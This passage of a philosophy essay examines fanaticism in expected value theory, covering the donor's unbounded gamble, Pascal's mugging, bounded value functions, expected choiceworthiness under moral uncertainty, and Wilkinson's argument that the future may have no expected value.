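which grows without limit. If the donor maximises expected value, she must choose the gamble, and she would have to choose it over any finite number of certain rescues. Yet there is a 15 in 16 chance that it will save eight people or fewer.

No real charity could save an unlimited number of people, so suppose the gamble can save at most 2²³, or about 8.4 million. The first 24 possible results each add ½ to the expectation, and all longer runs of tails, which lead to the maximum, together add another ½. The gamble now has an expectation of 12.5 lives, still more than the other option's 10. If the maximum were 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, the two options would tie. So the donor's reason to prefer the gamble comes entirely from results above that number, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 524,000.

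Caution helps only with some gambles of this kind. Someone who maximises the expected square root of the number saved considers the uncapped gamble as good as saving about 2.9 people for certain. But if the number saved quadruples with each toss instead of doubling, its expected square root is infinite. For any function that increases without limit, we can design a gamble whose rewards grow fast enough to make the function's expectation infinite.

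These gambles conflict with the continuity axiom, if we apply it to prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes. The uncapped gamble is better than saving 10 people, which is better than saving no one. Continuity therefore implies that some chance of playing the gamble, with no one saved otherwise, is exactly as good as saving 10. But any chance above zero, even one in a billion, has an infinite expectation and so is better than saving 10. A person who maximises the expectation of an unbounded function therefore can't satisfy continuity for every prospect. The expectation also can't explain why saving one more person in every outcome of the gamble would be better, because both versions have an infinite expectation.

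### Decisions that turn on tiny probabilities

A single finite promise can cause a similar problem. In a story by Nick Bostrom, which Barrington retells, an unarmed mugger promises to repay Pascal handsomely if he hands over his wallet. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day, he should hand it over as long as he thinks there is more than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that the mugger will keep his promise. Anyone who makes a large enough promise could therefore take his wallet.

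There is nevertheless a serious argument for accepting such results. Suppose a large enough increase in the number of people who would be saved can always make up for a 1 per cent reduction in the chance of success. A 99 per cent chance of saving some larger number of people is then better than saving 10 for certain, a 98.01 per cent chance of saving an even larger number is better than that, and so on. After 1,375 steps, the chance of success is below one in a million. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving 10 people for certain. To avoid this conclusion, one must give up transitivity or hold that at some point no increase in the number saved makes up for a 1 per cent reduction in the chance. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* contains an argument of this form.

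Giving value an upper limit is one way to block the argument. As the value of an outcome approaches the limit, saving more people adds less and less, until it can't make up for even a slight reduction in the chance of success. The donor's gamble then has a finite expectation, and Pascal need not hand over his wallet if the limit is low enough.

But Barrington shows that such a limit can make a dollar worth more than another life to someone whose choices will save many people. Suppose saving one life is worth 1 million units, a dollar is worth 1 unit, and the value of saving lives can never exceed 5 million units. After the first life, the next 4,999,999 lives are together worth less than 4 million units, or less than 0.8 each on average. The president of a charity that is about to save 5 million people should then keep a dollar rather than spend it to save one more person. Bradley Monton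 similarly objects that another orphan's wellbeing matters just as much however many orphans we are already helping. If each life adds the same value, the function has no limit, and it would be ad hoc to introduce one only to avoid unwelcome conclusions about gambles.

The donor could instead keep the function and ignore very unlikely states of the world. Suppose she ignores any state with a probability below 1 in 1,000. If each possible number of tosses is a separate state, she ignores every game that lasts 10 tosses or more, because a game of exactly 10 tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The remaining results have an expectation of about 4.5 lives, so she saves the 10. But if she treats "10 tosses or more" as a single state, its probability is 1 in 512, so she must take it into account, and its expectation is infinite. Her choice therefore depends on how she describes the game, as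 in the case of Boris and Doris.

Barrington adds that someone who ignores a risk can't care how large it is or how bad the result would be. She would be indifferent between two risks of death below her threshold even if one were a thousand times as likely as the other. She would also refuse any bet on a state she ignores, however favourable the odds, because she treats its probability as zero. These consequences seem at least as bad as those of limiting value, since they affect ordinary choices about safety.

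Tarsney's dominance rule lets the donor decline many long shots without a limit on value or a threshold for probabilities, but it does not require the donor to maximise expected value.

### Moral theories with enormous stakes

The problem is harder to avoid for people who respond to moral uncertainty by maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose someone is almost certain of a theory on which keeping a promise is better than breaking it by 1 unit, but has a credence of one in a million in a theory on which breaking it is better by 10 million units. Breaking the promise then has the higher expected choiceworthiness by about 9 units, so she must break it, following a theory she is almost sure is false.

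Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, adds that the rule might not recommend any option when stakes are infinite. For any option, a person may have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely good and some in a theory on which it is infinitely bad. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the option would then have no defined expected choiceworthiness.

She could choose the option for which the probability of infinite good exceeds the probability of infinite bad by the most. But then she might have to choose near-certain suffering on an enormous scale over an astronomical amount of certain happiness, if the suffering came with a slightly better chance of infinite good. She could instead use *surreal numbers*, which include infinite quantities that one can subtract from each other and multiply by probabilities. This restores the comparisons, but even a tiny probability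 of an infinite amount outweighs every finite amount, so theories with infinite stakes would still determine her choices.

MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord reply that whatever solves these problems for uncertainty about facts will probably solve them for uncertainty about morality too. Baker argues that one possible solution, limiting value, doesn't carry over. A person who is unsure only about the facts could adopt a single value function with an upper limit. But when she is unsure about morality, the value functions come from the moral theories she considers, and some of these functions have no upper limit. One example is the theory that an option is as choiceworthy as the total welfare it can be expected to produce. She could also consider a version with an upper limit, but as long as she gives any credence to the original, its stakes can still determine what she does.

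A defender of expected choiceworthiness might try to exclude theories with enormous stakes by arguing that a moral theory specifies what utility function a person should adopt, and that rational utility functions are always bounded. Baker answers that it seems rational to value every happy day equally and to be neutral about risks to the number of such days, which requires an unbounded function. Philosophers disagree about this, but the defender's argument needs certainty that unbounded functions are irrational. Few people could claim that certainty, so the defender can't exclude these theories by relying on an uncertain theory of rationality.

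MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also discuss using statistical methods to rescale theories so that none dominates. Baker objects that this makes the rule insensitive to how much is at stake, a problem Lockhart's proposal shares. Baker concludes that the rule is much less plausible than rivals that don't let improbable theories take over. Some of those rivals also have serious faults, such as depending on how we count theories, so the objection is strong but not decisive.

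### Does the future have an expected value?

The expected value of an option can be undefined even if every outcome has a finite value. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, gives the example of the *Pasadena game*, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the outcome has a value of 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each value by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives the series

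1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

The sum of the terms in this order approaches about 0.69. If we take two negative terms after each positive one, the sum approaches about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson argues that every option we ever face may lack an expected value, if we count the lives of future people equally and add up their value. One argument is that someone might one day play a game whose payoff has no expectation. If the probability of this is above zero, the total value of the future has no expectation either, because a mixture that includes such a game has none. He doesn't find this argument conclusive, since we may know that nobody will ever play the game. It is also harder to show that we should give some probability to every possible *distribution* of value than to every possible amount.

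His main argument uses a model of the distant future. He considers a time beyond which we can't predict any particular events, and supposes that life has spread to many clusters too far apart to affect one another. In each period, each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of starting a new one. If these chances are equal, the average number of clusters stays constant. Life will eventually die out, but because there is no limit to how long that might take, the expected total of years lived in all the clusters is infinite.

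Suppose we are also unsure whether an average year in a cluster contains more good or more bad. Both the possible good and the possible bad then have infinite expectations, and their sum is undefined. Wilkinson represents this with a simpler distribution that he calls the *Aquila game*. It gives the total value v a probability density of

a/(b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. For large values, multiplying v by 100 reduces the chance of getting at least that much by a factor of only about 10. Very large values are therefore likely enough to keep adding to the expectation without limit, on both the positive and the negative side.

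One could object that life can't keep spreading forever, that a single disaster might destroy every cluster at once, or that future people are more likely to be happy than miserable. Wilkinson replies that we don't *know* that growth must stop or that such a disaster is possible. If the model has even a small probability of being right, the overall expectation is undefined. It remains undefined even if happiness is more likely than misery, as long as there is some chance of misery on an enormous scale. This reply requires giving the model a probability above zero, so someone who thinks we know that life can't continue without limit could reject it. Wilkinson allows a similar response to the Pasadena game.

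If he is right, expected value theory doesn't even imply that two breakfast cereals are equally good when choosing either one leads to exactly the same probabilities for the future. An official who counts all value impartially can no longer prefer response A because 500 is more than 400, since the total value of the world has no expectation under either response.

A natural repair is to take the expectation of the difference in value between the options in each state of the world. If the official's choice changes nothing beyond the outbreak, the value of the future cancels out, and A is better by an expected 100 lives. But the people she saves will have descendants, and even small changes in who meets whom can change who is born. If the futures that follow A and B differ in some states, the difference in value may have no expectation either.

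Curving or bounding the value function could restore a defined expectation, and Wilkinson regards this as a possible new argument for sensitivity to risk. He doesn't endorse the argument, because he thinks we can extend expected value theory and stay risk-neutral. He argues that several existing extensions fail to evaluate the kind of future he describes but that a stronger one succeeds.

The official can make some comparisons without extending expected value theory. For example, Tarsney's argument that A dominates B doesn't require the value of the rest of the world to have an expectation. But if one option also makes humanity slightly more likely to survive into the distant future, then in Wilkinson's model it raises the chance of both extremely good and extremely bad totals, so neither option dominates. To compare them while remaining risk-neutral, she needs a principle that goes beyond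 taking expectations, and that principle needs its own justification.
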